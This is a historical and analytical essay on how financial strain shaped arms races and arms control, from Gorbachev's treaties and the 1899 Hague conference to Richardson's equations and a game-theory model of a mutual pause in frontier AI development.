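### From strain to treaties

A few months before he became party leader in March 1985, Gorbachev said that only much faster growth would keep the Soviet Union a great power. Once in office, he at first abandoned the earlier restraint on the military budget and included an increase in the five-year plan for 1986–90. He also escalated the war in Afghanistan to try to end it. Brooks and Wohlforth think he expected his first economic programme, "acceleration", to pay for all this.

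Gorbachev was gloomier in private. On 4 October 1986 he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race was beyond Soviet capabilities and that "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit". That autumn he said that the Americans hoped to exhaust the Soviet Union economically. On 11 October he met Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, where they came close to agreeing to eliminate all their ballistic missiles. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defence programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

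Gorbachev's economic policy of acceleration had clearly failed by 1988, before he made his largest concessions. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988, and the state's internal debt rose from 20 to 36 per cent.

| Step | Date | What the Soviet Union gave up | What it got in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | December 1987 | 1,846 missiles | 846 American missiles |
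| Speech at the United Nations | December 1988 | 500,000 troops | No promised cut |
| CFE Treaty (conventional forces in Europe) | November 1990 | A large lead in tanks and artillery | Equal ceilings for the two alliances |
| START (long-range nuclear weapons) | July 1991 | Half its heaviest missiles, among other cuts | Equal overall ceilings |

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied equally to both sides, but the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy. It also gave up the Oka, which its own generals said fell short of the range limit, and accepted American inspectors on its soil. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had made "such a lopsided deal" because it was in trouble and could not stay isolated. Soviet military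 spending was still rising when Gorbachev signed the treaty, which can't have saved much money by itself because the missiles already existed.

The troop cut of December 1988 was unilateral retrenchment in a much more expensive part of the armed forces. After Gorbachev's speech announcing it, the Politburo discussed whether to publish the true defence burden to head off criticism at home. Gorbachev refused, arguing that the real figure would make the cut look absurdly small. Defence minister Dmitry Yazov later said that the military had supplied the data and thought the step reasonable. In January 1989 Gorbachev announced a 14 per cent cut in the military budget, and spending finally began to fall.

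The CFE Treaty gave each alliance the same ceilings, including 20,000 tanks, so the Soviet side had to destroy more weapons because it started with more. By the time the treaty was signed, the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and the Soviet alliance was breaking up. The Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

START was the most evenly matched of the three treaties, even though the Soviet economy was at its weakest by then. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission overseeing the arms industry, told colleagues that they needed the treaty "like we need bread and water" and could accept a two-to-one disadvantage. The Soviets did not have to accept one, because the two nuclear arsenals were already roughly equal, which made equal limits the natural terms, and because economic weakness did not make Soviet missiles any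 less dangerous.

### The case that money did most of the work

When Brooks and Wohlforth wrote, dozens of scholars were attributing the end of the Cold War to "new thinking", the belief in Gorbachev's circle that neither side could be secure unless the other was and that the West need not be an enemy. Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that the ideas were real but argued that they had spread and prevailed largely because the Soviet economy was failing. They also argued that previous scholars had not measured the economic pressure carefully enough to rule this out. They study what they call retrenchment, which is any scaling back of forces and foreign commitments, whether or not a rival matches it.

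They first explain why the Soviet Union should have been unusually sensitive to decline. It had one main rival, which gained from any ground it lost, whereas a declining Britain could hope that the countries overtaking it would quarrel with one another. The Soviet Union had also never been ahead, and a challenger that stops catching up has to find another role, while a leading power can slip for decades and remain the leader.

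Russia's traditional response was to squeeze consumers and spend the money on weapons technology. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Moscow did not do this because technology had become too expensive to develop alone. Western companies were sharing research costs and spreading production across many countries, above all in industries such as computing and aerospace that also supplied Western armed forces. Recorded alliances between companies in information technology and biotechnology rose from about 6 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union had no part in this, and Western governments restricted what it could buy. To get access, it first had to become less threatening. Gorbachev legalised foreign investment in 1987, and in December 1988, the month of the troop cuts, he allowed foreigners to hold majority stakes in joint ventures.

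The best evidence for the economic explanation comes from Soviet hardliners. If new ideas had been decisive, people who rejected those ideas should have drawn a different lesson from the same figures. Yet Yazov, who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said afterwards that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose the whole of NATO and had to keep reducing its most expensive weapons. Akhromeev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the economic possibilities for confrontation were exhausted. Their testimony is more convincing than most memoirs because both men had good reason to say that the Soviet Union could have carried on, which would have let them blame Gorbachev for everything that followed.

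### Ideas and leadership

The political scientist Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and officials. Matthew Evangelista, also a political scientist, emphasises contacts across borders, through which groups outside government brought new ideas about security to Moscow. Archie Brown, a historian of Soviet politics, gives most weight to the arrival of a new leader with new ideas in an office that already held enormous power. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, also put the new thinking at the centre of his account, as David Holloway notes in a commentary on one of Chernyaev's essays. Chernyaev saw the policymaking first-hand, but he was not a neutral judge of how much his own side's ideas mattered.

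In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), English replies to Brooks and Wohlforth. He agrees that economic decline was necessary for reform but denies that it was sufficient. He argues that the new thinkers acted from conviction, that Gorbachev had intended radical change from the start, and that many hardliners obstructed arms control for as long as they could. In his view, Yazov supported Gorbachev's policy partly to keep his job as minister. Evangelista also doubts that the military helped start the reforms, but accepts that the shortage of resources weakened its opposition to them.

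English also points to an alternative recalled by General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the general staff. Gareev said that he and his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had wanted to drop costly clients in the Third World, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching the Americans weapon for weapon.

In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) reply that they called retrenchment the most likely response to decline, not an inevitable one. They object that English doesn't say how likely the alternatives were, though their own "most likely" is not much more precise. On Yazov, they cite the biography that English had used against them, which says the minister commissioned a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century and was most impressed by the troop cuts that followed defeat in the Crimean War. They also point out that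 the generals' plan included a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers, which makes it a hardliner's version of retrenchment.

Gareev wanted to cut waste so that the Soviet Union could compete better, which would have required no treaties or inspectors. He also wanted a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the Soviet effort to build the hydrogen bomb. His plan might well have failed, given how much of Soviet science already worked for the military. Even so, it shows that a government can agree that it is overspending and still want to stay in the arms race.

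On the whole, Brooks and Wohlforth explain better than their critics why the Soviet Union cut back at all, but the critics better explain the form the cuts took. A shortage of money does not explain why Gorbachev let in foreign inspectors or why he did not use force to save the Eastern European governments in 1989. Brooks and Wohlforth allow that ideas may explain these finer decisions. Suri's survey of the historians' debate, *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (2024), likewise gives prominence to both leaders and economic change.

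### Did "Star Wars" bankrupt the Soviet Union?

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences against ballistic missiles. Newspapers soon named it "Star Wars". According to a popular story, the Soviet Union ruined its economy trying to match it.

The timing counts against the view that Star Wars exhausted the Soviet economy. Soviet growth had been slowing for two decades when Reagan announced the programme in 1983, and the defence burden was already enormous. Gorbachev did raise military spending in his first five-year plan, but Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this to his faith in faster growth and in the arms industry as a source of productivity. The deficits that followed had other causes too, including cheap oil and the tax revenue lost to his campaign against alcohol. The Soviet Union never built a comparable system, and many of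 its scientists expected that decoys and extra warheads would defeat the American one for far less than it cost to build.

SDI may still have pushed Gorbachev to negotiate because he feared what it would cost the Soviet Union later. His warning to the Politburo in October 1986 was about the next round of the arms race, which would have included a large missile defence component. But SDI also made an agreement harder to reach. The Reykjavik talks collapsed over it, and the INF Treaty became possible only after Gorbachev stopped insisting, in February 1987, that Reagan limit the programme first. He probably would not have dropped that demand if the Soviet government had believed SDI would bankrupt it.

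There is a better case for American pressure in general. Trachtenberg describes a deliberate "cost-imposing strategy" of the kind Schelling had analysed in the 1960s. In May 1982, ten months before the SDI speech, Reagan's national security adviser said publicly that the United States must force the Soviet Union "to bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings". According to the historian Hal Brands, whom Trachtenberg cites, Reagan wanted to push Moscow into a reasonable settlement, not to bring about its total collapse. Many experts thought the strategy foolish. Ivan Selin, a former Pentagon official, said in 1982 that it was "absolutely crazy" to think American military measures could impoverish the Soviet economy. Soviet leaders were more worried than Selin expected, so the pressure probably did add to their reasons for settling, but the economic weakness itself predated Reagan.

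Trachtenberg further asks why falling behind in other weapons so frightened Soviet leaders, when nuclear weapons should have allowed even a poor Soviet Union to deter an attack. Nobody has fully answered this question. Campbell Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, also argues that any explanation must put nuclear weapons at the centre. Nuclear weapons may have made Soviet concessions easier. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest in passing that the arsenal provided a margin of safety, which let cautious officials accept cuts elsewhere.

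### Did decline make restraint inevitable?

In the early 1980s, most Western observers who noticed the Soviet Union's economic troubles expected them to make it more dangerous. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik all predicted an aggressive foreign policy. The Columbia political scientist Seweryn Bialer and a co-author thought that Moscow would respond to American pressure by cutting consumption and would "arm and arm and arm, regardless of cost". The diplomat George Kennan was one of the few who expected moderation. Trachtenberg objects that the pessimists seldom offered evidence, and he cites later research on other declining powers that mostly supports Kennan. The pessimists were wrong about the outcome, but their prediction was not silly, since Japan had responded to a much stronger rival by arming in the 1930s.

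The delay is the strongest evidence that economic decline did not make the cuts inevitable. About a quarter of a century passed between the first clear signs of the slowdown and the first real cut in military spending. Even if the slowdown is dated from the mid-1970s, as Brooks and Wohlforth argue, the cut took more than ten years. During that time three ageing leaders saw the problem and tried to contain it, and Gorbachev at first made it worse. Each could put off the decision because an economy growing by 2 per cent a year does not suddenly run out of money. Gorbachev made his biggest cuts only after his own reforms had failed and the budget was out of control. If he had reformed more cautiously, or if the party had chosen someone else in 1985, the Soviet Union might have struggled on for years with a large army and a shrinking share of world output.

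The delay also meant that the savings from lower military spending were too small and came too late to rescue the economy. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, less than five months after Gorbachev signed START. The treaty did not come into force until December 1994, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had inherited some of the missiles and first had to agree to give them up.

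## Other arms races in which money ran short

The Washington and Soviet cases both ended in treaties. Other governments have been under as much financial strain from an arms race and have still bought the weapons or gone to war. Russia's reluctance to pay for new guns led to a conference in 1899 but no limits. Argentina and Chile did sign a naval treaty, in 1902, after running out of credit. Germany lost its naval race with Britain before 1914 and moved its money to the army without signing a treaty. In 1939 a German government whose rearmament was straining the economy invaded Poland.

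### Russia's field guns and the Hague conference of 1899

By early 1898 Germany and France had given their armies better field guns. Russia and Austria-Hungary, which expected to fight each other one day, had not yet caught up, and doing so would be expensive. Alexei Kuropatkin, the Russian war minister, suggested that the two countries agree to keep their old guns, since neither would gain if both bought new ones.

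Sergei Witte, the finance minister, wanted the saving but thought the offer was naive. He reasoned that the Austrians might decide Russia was nearly bankrupt and buy the guns to force Russia to do the same, or they might decide Russia was saving up for an attack. Either suspicion would also damage Russian credit abroad. Witte proposed putting the idea to every country at once, so that none would feel singled out. In August 1898 the foreign minister, Count Muravyov, handed the ambassadors in St Petersburg an appeal from Tsar Nicholas II to stop the growth of armaments.

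This story comes from the Daily Telegraph's correspondent in St Petersburg, a friend of Witte's, and appeared in New Zealand in the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907). It makes Witte look clever, which is a reason for caution, but the French military attaché had reported within weeks of the appeal that the cost of the new artillery horrified Witte. The Tsar may also have been sincere. He had seen a book by Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that new weapons had made war unthinkable. The historian Geoffrey Best guesses in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that the Tsar's motives were mixed.

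Russia was under cost pressure, but it was well short of exhaustion and could have paid for the guns. In the correspondent's account, Witte told Muravyov that he would find the money if the war minister said the guns were really necessary. Kuropatkin told the French attaché that Russia had spent ten million roubles on readying its ports that autumn, during the Anglo-French quarrel over Fashoda, in Sudan. The chief of the general staff even hoped to gain from a limit on troops, because he calculated that the army would be better able to attack if it spent less on keeping men under arms and more on railways to the frontier.

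The conference met at The Hague in May 1899. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* prints the proposals that the Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, made in June. Under these, no country would increase its peacetime army or its military budget for five years. For three years, none would increase its naval budget, and each would announce in advance the tonnage it meant to build and the number of sailors it would employ. Colonial troops would be exempt. Four days later Gilinsky explained that Russia had no colonies in the strict sense, so it would treat as colonial its troops in Central Asia and on the Amur, near the Chinese border. Russia faced Britain and Japan in these regions.

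The German delegate, Gross von Schwarzhoff, was replying to this plan when he gave his assurance about his country's growing wealth. According to The Spectator, the other delegates "sat thunderstruck" and the plan had effectively failed. The magazine thought he had missed the point, because a thousand men in barracks eat potatoes when they could be planting them.

His technical objections were better. He said the number of soldiers is a poor measure of an army, whose strength also depends on training, reserves, fortresses and railways. A country could therefore keep to the limit and still become much stronger, as the Russian chief of staff had privately worked out. Germany also had a law that enlarged its army every year until 1902 or 1903, which a freeze would have violated. Even sympathetic countries had trouble with the plan. Baron de Bildt, speaking for Sweden and Norway, said that much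 of the Swedish army still followed a system two centuries old, and that his government could not promise to leave it unchanged for five more years.

Every member of the military sub-committee except Gilinsky rejected the proposal. The French delegate, Léon Bourgeois, said that France could also easily afford its military spending, but that both countries would grow even richer if they used some of the money productively. He persuaded the committee to resolve unanimously that a limit on military spending was "greatly to be desired", but the resolution did not require any government to change its budget.

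A smaller Russian proposal, put forward by Gilinsky, would have banned gunpowder stronger than the kinds already in use, partly to save money. Captain Crozier of the United States pointed out that a new powder might produce more gas at a lower temperature, which would make it more powerful and also wear out the guns more slowly. Banning it could therefore raise costs. The delegates agreed with him and dropped the idea.

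The delegates hardly discussed verification. When they considered a ban on new small arms, a Dutch delegate said that it would insult states to presume them capable of breaking their word, and the senior German delegate agreed. According to Best, the matter ended there. A budget freeze would have been especially hard to verify, because a government can move military spending into other accounts, as the Soviet Union later did on a large scale.

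The proposal failed mainly because Germany did not need it. Witte had foreseen that a rival might take an offer to save money as weakness, and sending the offer to everyone did not prevent this. In 1900 Russia adopted a quick-firing field gun of its own.

### Argentina and Chile in 1902

Argentina and Chile had a long, disputed border in the Andes, and both had navies far too big for them. According to Garay's *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)* (2012), Chile had more warship tonnage per inhabitant than any other country, and Argentina ranked above Britain. Neither could build large warships itself, so both bought them in Europe with borrowed money.

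The Argentine president, Julio Roca, warned the Chilean ambassador that for every warship Chile acquired, Argentina would buy two. He came close to keeping his word. When Chile bought one cruiser, Argentina bought two larger and faster ones. Chile then used its gold reserves to order two ships of 11,000 tons, and Argentina responded by ordering two of 15,000 tons and six destroyers. One Chilean politician said he would sell the main square of Santiago to pay for the war if he had to.

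Chile had trouble borrowing well before the race ended. In 1898 its finance minister admitted that he could not get a new loan in Europe. He borrowed £400,000 from the Banco de Tarapacá instead, and the government pretended it was a domestic transaction and not a loan, because news of the loan would have ruined Chile's credit abroad. The race went on for four more years, and by the end, Garay writes, the treasuries of both countries were close to collapse.

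Two London banks helped end the naval arms race between Argentina and Chile. Barings had almost failed in 1890 because of its heavy lending to Argentina, and Rothschilds was Chile's leading lender. A war would probably have led both countries to default. In March 1902 the two banks joined the search for a settlement and pressed the British government to stop the sale of warships. Without new credit or British support, Argentina and Chile signed the Pacts of May on 28 May.

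The agreements included a treaty of arbitration, arrangements for marking the border, and a naval convention that barred both countries from acquiring more warships for five years. Argentina had the stronger navy when it signed. Garay thinks the pacts confirmed its lead, though the encyclopedia entry *May Pacts (1902)* describes the result as rough parity. In return, Argentina accepted that the Pacific coast was Chile's area of influence. This mattered a great deal to Chile because Peru and Bolivia had been hoping Argentina would help them recover territory they had lost to Chile.

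Argentina and Chile also had to get rid of the ships they had on order. Britain bought Chile's two battleships in December 1903, partly to keep Russia from getting them. Japan bought two Argentine cruisers and was using them against Russia within a few months. The sales gave both sellers some of their money back, which few governments that scrap weapons can expect.

The banks' intervention explains the timing of the settlement well. The two countries had quarrelled over the border for decades and had been under financial strain since at least 1899, but they settled within three months of their lenders stepping in. Both depended on London for ships and loans, so they ran short of credit together, and neither could hope to keep buying while the other could not. The political bargain probably explains why the peace lasted. A country that still expected to fight over its border would have had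 good reason to start buying ships again when the five years ended.

Argentina did start buying warships again, but in response to Brazil, which had ordered dreadnoughts in Britain. Argentina ordered two of its own, and Chile followed. Garay complains that historians have missed this connection by studying these rivalries two countries at a time. The 1902 agreement is also easy to overlook. In the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, for example, the naval historian Daniel Moran calls the Washington treaty of 1922 the first successful arms control agreement.

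### The Anglo-German naval race

Before 1914 Britain and Germany each expected the other to run out of money. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. In Moran's account, he planned to build sixty large ships, at three a year for twenty years. Britain would then need ninety to keep its margin, and the Germans judged that it could not afford that many while also defending its empire. Tirpitz (1920) recalled in *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, that the British did not take his programme seriously at first because they thought Germany's budget was too small for a first-class fleet.

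The British were closer to the truth, although Germany was not a poor country. Its central government depended heavily on customs duties and taxes on goods, while the German states kept most of the income tax. Rich landowners fought any direct tax on property. The price of a battleship rose by about 20 per cent between 1900 and 1905. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, which was even bigger and more expensive and made all earlier battleships obsolete.

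Germany and Britain both had to raise money for their fleets in 1909. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, proposed an inheritance tax and resigned after the Reichstag, the German parliament, rejected it. Britain's Liberal government was split between building four dreadnoughts and building six, but decided on eight in a single year. To pay for them and for old-age pensions, it raised taxes on the wealthy in the People's Budget, and accepted a constitutional crisis when the House of Lords rejected the budget.

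Cost did bring Britain and Germany to negotiate. Churchill, who became navy minister in 1911, called the race "folly, pitiful folly" and warned that spending would keep rising until the race stopped. In February 1912 the war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss a limit. The day before he arrived, the Kaiser presented a bill for more ships, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Haldane Mission*. The Germans also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British refused.

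The historian Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), thinks these talks never had a chance. He agrees with the Germans of the time that Britain wanted to keep its lead more cheaply. Successive German chancellors, who had to find the money for the fleet, wanted an agreement, as did most of their civilian advisers on foreign policy. But they could not overrule Tirpitz, who was building the fleet and blocked an agreement.

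Germany then gave up the naval race in practice. When war came, Britain had forty-five dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, to Germany's twenty-six. German critics of the navy had long argued that the money should go to the army, which would have to fight France and Russia. The army got most of the new money in 1912 and 1913. According to Mental Floss, the combined army and navy budget rose from 1.3 billion marks in 1911 to 2.4 billion in 1913. The Social Democrats, who opposed military expansion, accepted some of the increase because it came with a tax on inherited estates.

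Germany could not agree on taxes for battleships in 1909, yet it nearly doubled its defence spending a few years later. Its tax limits were real, but they depended on what the money was for and who would pay. Running short of money for one weapon did not make Germany more peaceful. Britain saved some money because it no longer had to fear losing its naval lead, but France and Russia responded to the larger German army by enlarging their own.

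Bönker thinks that the naval race did not cause the First World War and that diplomats had learned to work around it by 1914. But defeat in the race added to German leaders' fear that their country was losing its place as a world power, and he thinks they would not have taken the risks they took in July 1914 without that fear. If he is right, a country that drops out of a race because of the cost may become more dangerous.

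### Germany in 1938 and 1939

Adolf Hitler's government began rearming soon after it took power in 1933. *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (Gordon 2008), a review of Adam Tooze's economic history of the regime, reports his finding that rearmament accounted for more than 80 per cent of the increase in public spending. Unemployment fell from 25 per cent in 1932 to below 5 per cent by 1936 or 1937. With few unemployed people left to hire, arms factories then had to draw extra workers from elsewhere.

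Foreign currency was even scarcer than labour. Germany imported much of its iron ore, oil and rubber, and some of its food. It had to export goods to pay for them, but factories and steel used for tanks could not be used to make exports. The government could have made exports cheaper by devaluing its currency, as most of its neighbours did in 1936, but it refused, so the shortage was partly its own doing. Gordon finds the usual explanations for the refusal unconvincing.

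In January 1939 Hjalmar Schacht, head of Germany's central bank, warned Hitler that military spending risked serious inflation. Hitler dismissed him. Germany invaded Poland in September, and Britain and France declared war. Historians still argue about whether economic strain helped bring the war forward.

The British historian Tim Mason thought economic strain pushed Nazi Germany towards war, and defended the argument in *The domestic dynamics of Nazi conquests*. He believed that Germany faced a domestic crisis by 1939. Workers were scarce and could press for higher wages, and the Nazi leaders, who remembered the revolution of 1918, were unwilling to cut living standards sharply. They could not keep rearming at the same pace without cutting consumption, but they would not slow down. In his view, war offered a way out because Germany could take labour and raw materials from the countries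 it conquered.

Consumption figures partly support Mason. Gordon cites an index of real consumption per person that rose from 88 in 1933 to 100 in 1936 and 108 in 1939. A government free to sacrifice consumption for the army would not have allowed that rise. But the same figures make it hard to believe that the country was close to revolt.

Richard Overy, another British historian, answered Mason in 1987. He accepted that the economy was under strain but saw no crisis, because the state had many ways to manage the strain, including price controls and schemes to make people save. He also thought that Hitler wanted a short war with Poland in 1939 and hoped that Britain and France would stay out. *Richard Overy*, a summary of his case on the Axis History Forum, adds that Hitler expected the seizure of the Czech lands in March and the conquest of Poland to keep rearmament going. A forum post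 is a weak source for a historian's views, but if the summary is right, Hitler saw conquest as a way of paying for weapons even if there was no crisis.

Tooze also rejects the idea of a domestic crisis, but gives the economy a larger role than Overy does. By 1939 shortages of steel and foreign currency were holding back German arms production, just as Britain and France were speeding up theirs and the United States was starting to do the same. In a passage quoted in the student journal *Populo Spring 2019*, Tooze says that Germany had "very little to gain from a continuation of the peacetime arms race". Hitler knew the production figures, and Tooze thinks he rightly concluded from them that Germany's chances would get worse if he waited.

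According to the forum summary, Overy objects that no document shows Hitler reasoning this way. The gap is serious, though dictators do not always write down their reasons, and Tooze's argument requires only that Hitler saw his lead disappearing. Economic strain probably affected the timing of the war more than the decision to fight one. Hitler had wanted land in eastern Europe since the 1920s, and Gordon agrees with Tooze that this desire was a main cause of German aggression. A treaty that saved money on tanks would not have given him any land. In April 1939 he renounced the 1935 naval agreement, the one arms limit he had agreed with Britain.

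Mason, Overy and Tooze disagree about how badly rearmament strained the German economy, but none of them thinks the strain made Hitler more willing to limit arms.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Some poor states have accepted great hardship to get nuclear weapons. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said that if India built a nuclear bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their own. India tested a device in 1974. Pakistan tested its own in May 1998, knowing that sanctions would follow and with very little foreign currency in reserve. North Korea kept up its nuclear programme through a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. It did agree in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, but that deal collapsed in 2002, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. Poverty was part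 of the reason both countries wanted the bomb, because they could never match the conventional forces of their much richer enemies and a small nuclear arsenal was a cheaper way to deter them.

### What separates agreement from the other outcomes

Six conditions seem to make it more likely that cost will lead to an agreement.

Economic strain is more likely to lead to restraint if both sides feel it at once, which is Huntington's condition, and if more spending buys no lasting lead. Britain could stay ahead of Germany by building more ships, so it would accept only a limit that kept it ahead. Those who have to find the money need a say in whether to stop, which Tirpitz denied to the German chancellors. Stopping also has to save money, and Captain Crozier's gunpowder shows that it may not. Each side must be able to tell whether the other is complying. Finally, the governments need time to bargain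 before one of them decides that its chances are getting worse and attacks.

The table applies these conditions to the four cases above, as well as to the Washington treaty and Gorbachev's treaties. The entries are rough judgements, and a few are debatable.

| Condition | The Hague, 1899 | Argentina and Chile, 1902 | Britain and Germany, to 1914 | Washington, 1922 | Germany, 1939 | Soviet treaties, 1987–91 |
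|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides feel the strain at once | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| More spending buys no lasting lead | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly | Yes, for Germany | Yes, in nuclear weapons |
| Those who pay also decide | Partly | Yes, through lenders | Not in Germany | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Stopping saves money | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little at first |
| Compliance can be seen | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, with inspectors |
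| There is time to bargain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Outcome** | A resolution, no limits | Treaty | No treaty, money moves to the army | Treaty | War | Treaties and unilateral cuts |

Huntington's condition of equal burdens holds fully only for Argentina and Chile. Agreement is still possible when one side is under much more strain, but the weaker side has to accept worse terms, as Gorbachev did over intermediate-range missiles. The prospect of saving money was present in nearly every case, so it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures very well. They differ most clearly in who decided and whether compliance was visible. All three successes did well on both counts, and every failure fell short on at least one. Large warships suit this kind of agreement because they take years to build and nobody can hide them.

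When more spending buys no lasting lead, a government may also prefer war to a limit, as Hitler did in 1939.

A pattern across six cases could easily be chance, because six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixty-four ways, and most of those combinations never occur here. The conditions also come from the history they are supposed to explain. Huntington knew about the treaty between Argentina and Chile when he wrote about equal burdens, so it cannot independently test his idea. And it is easier to conclude that a finance minister had real influence when one already knows that he got his way.

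Picking only successes would be worse, because it would leave out the cases in which a shortage of money did not produce a treaty, such as Russia in 1899, Germany in 1909 and 1939, and North Korea in the 1990s. Governments were short of money before every treaty in 1902, 1922 and the Gorbachev years, so someone who studied only those cases might conclude that shortages produce treaties. Estimating how often cost leads to agreement requires a list of all the arms races in which money ran short, including those that ended quietly when one side stopped ordering ships. No such list exists, and quiet endings are the hardest to find, because they leave no treaty or war for historians to explain.

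## What models of arms races say about cost

In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson counted only three great arms races, of which two had ended in the world wars and the third was still under way. Three cases were too few for reliable statistics, so he analysed the motives behind them and expressed these as equations. Later researchers built models in which governments choose whether to arm, and in 2026 several papers applied such models to AI. Depending on a model's assumptions, a heavier burden from arming can make a treaty easier to reach, push one side out of the race, or start a war.

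### Richardson's equations

The model describes two rival countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The expression dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to its rival, since the more arms the rival has, the faster the first country builds its own. The term −ax slows the buildup, because the more arms a country has, the more it pays for them and the more its people object. The university lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* describe the constant a as "the fatigue and expense of keeping up defenses". The constant g represents grievance, which would make the country arm even if its rival had no arms. It is negative if the country is content. The constants l, b and h are the second country's equivalents of k, a and g.

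Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually responds with l/b units, and the first answers each of those with k/a units. One round of reactions turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. Each round is smaller than the last if ab is greater than kl, so the race levels off, but if ab is less than kl, the rounds grow and the race keeps escalating. When the race levels off, the first country ends up with (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) units of arms and the second with (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

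The table sets k, l, g and h to 1, so that only fatigue varies.

| First country's fatigue (a) | Second country's fatigue (b) | ab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Runs away |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | Settles at 4 each |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Settles at 3 and 5 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.04 | Settles at 45 and 57.5 |

Two countries with fatigue of 0.8 would race forever. If one country's fatigue rises to 2, the race stops, even though the other's stays at 0.8. The country with more fatigue falls behind, with three units to its rival's five, much as the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States in the 1980s. A race that settles can still be ruinous. In the last row, fatigue of 1.3 is just enough to stop the growth, but only after both countries have armed more than ten times as heavily as in the row above.

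Two countries can race even if neither has a grievance against the other. With g and h at −1, meaning both are content, and fatigue at 0.8 each, they will disarm if they start with fewer than five units each but race if they start with more. Richardson thought Europe had been just above such a tipping point in 1909. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million that year to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total and got four points close to a straight line, which implied that spending would grow whenever it exceeded about £195 million.

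The line is fitted to just four points, and its slope gives only the difference between k and a, about 0.73 a year, assuming both alliances behaved alike. The slope can't show whether Europeans were very afraid of one another or simply didn't mind paying for arms.

Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the number *a* could measure fatigue, but it could equally measure how quickly a country moves towards the arms level it wants, or how slowly its bureaucracy works. The equation is the same in each case, so a statistical estimate of *a* is not necessarily an estimate of cost pressure. Two rivals' military budgets may also grow steadily because of their own arms industries rather than in response to each other. Surveys of the research have found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. Data for India and Pakistan fitted one fairly well from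 1962 until about 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

The model also leaves out most of what happened in the historical cases. Richardson's countries have no foresight, so their fatigue depends on the arms they already have, whereas Kato Tomosaburo saw in 1919 that Japan would never be able to finish its fleet. They can't bargain, so a fatigued country builds less and gets nothing in return. They also have no budgets, so in a runaway race their arms levels, x and y, grow without limit. Smith says this could in principle mean bankruptcy as well as war. Richardson interpreted it as war, and pointed out that no state was known to have gone bankrupt from an arms race. He fairly described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", but governments considering a treaty have usually thought about the consequences.

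### A game about pausing AI

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to ask whether two countries could keep to a pause in frontier AI development, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. The model includes costs for each country and a choice between pausing and secretly advancing. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

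A country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half the control, so surviving is worth 3 in total. If one country succeeds in advancing alone, it takes all the control, and surviving is worth 5 to it. Racing costs c, which is 0.8 in the baseline, and pausing costs d, which is 0.2.

| What the country does | What its rival does | Calculation | Payoff |
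|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | Pauses | 0.8 × 5 − c | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × 3 − d | 2.5 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × 3 − c | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − d | 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If both paused, each would get 2.5. Cooperation is therefore worth 1.5 to each side, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6, or two-fifths, from saved development costs.

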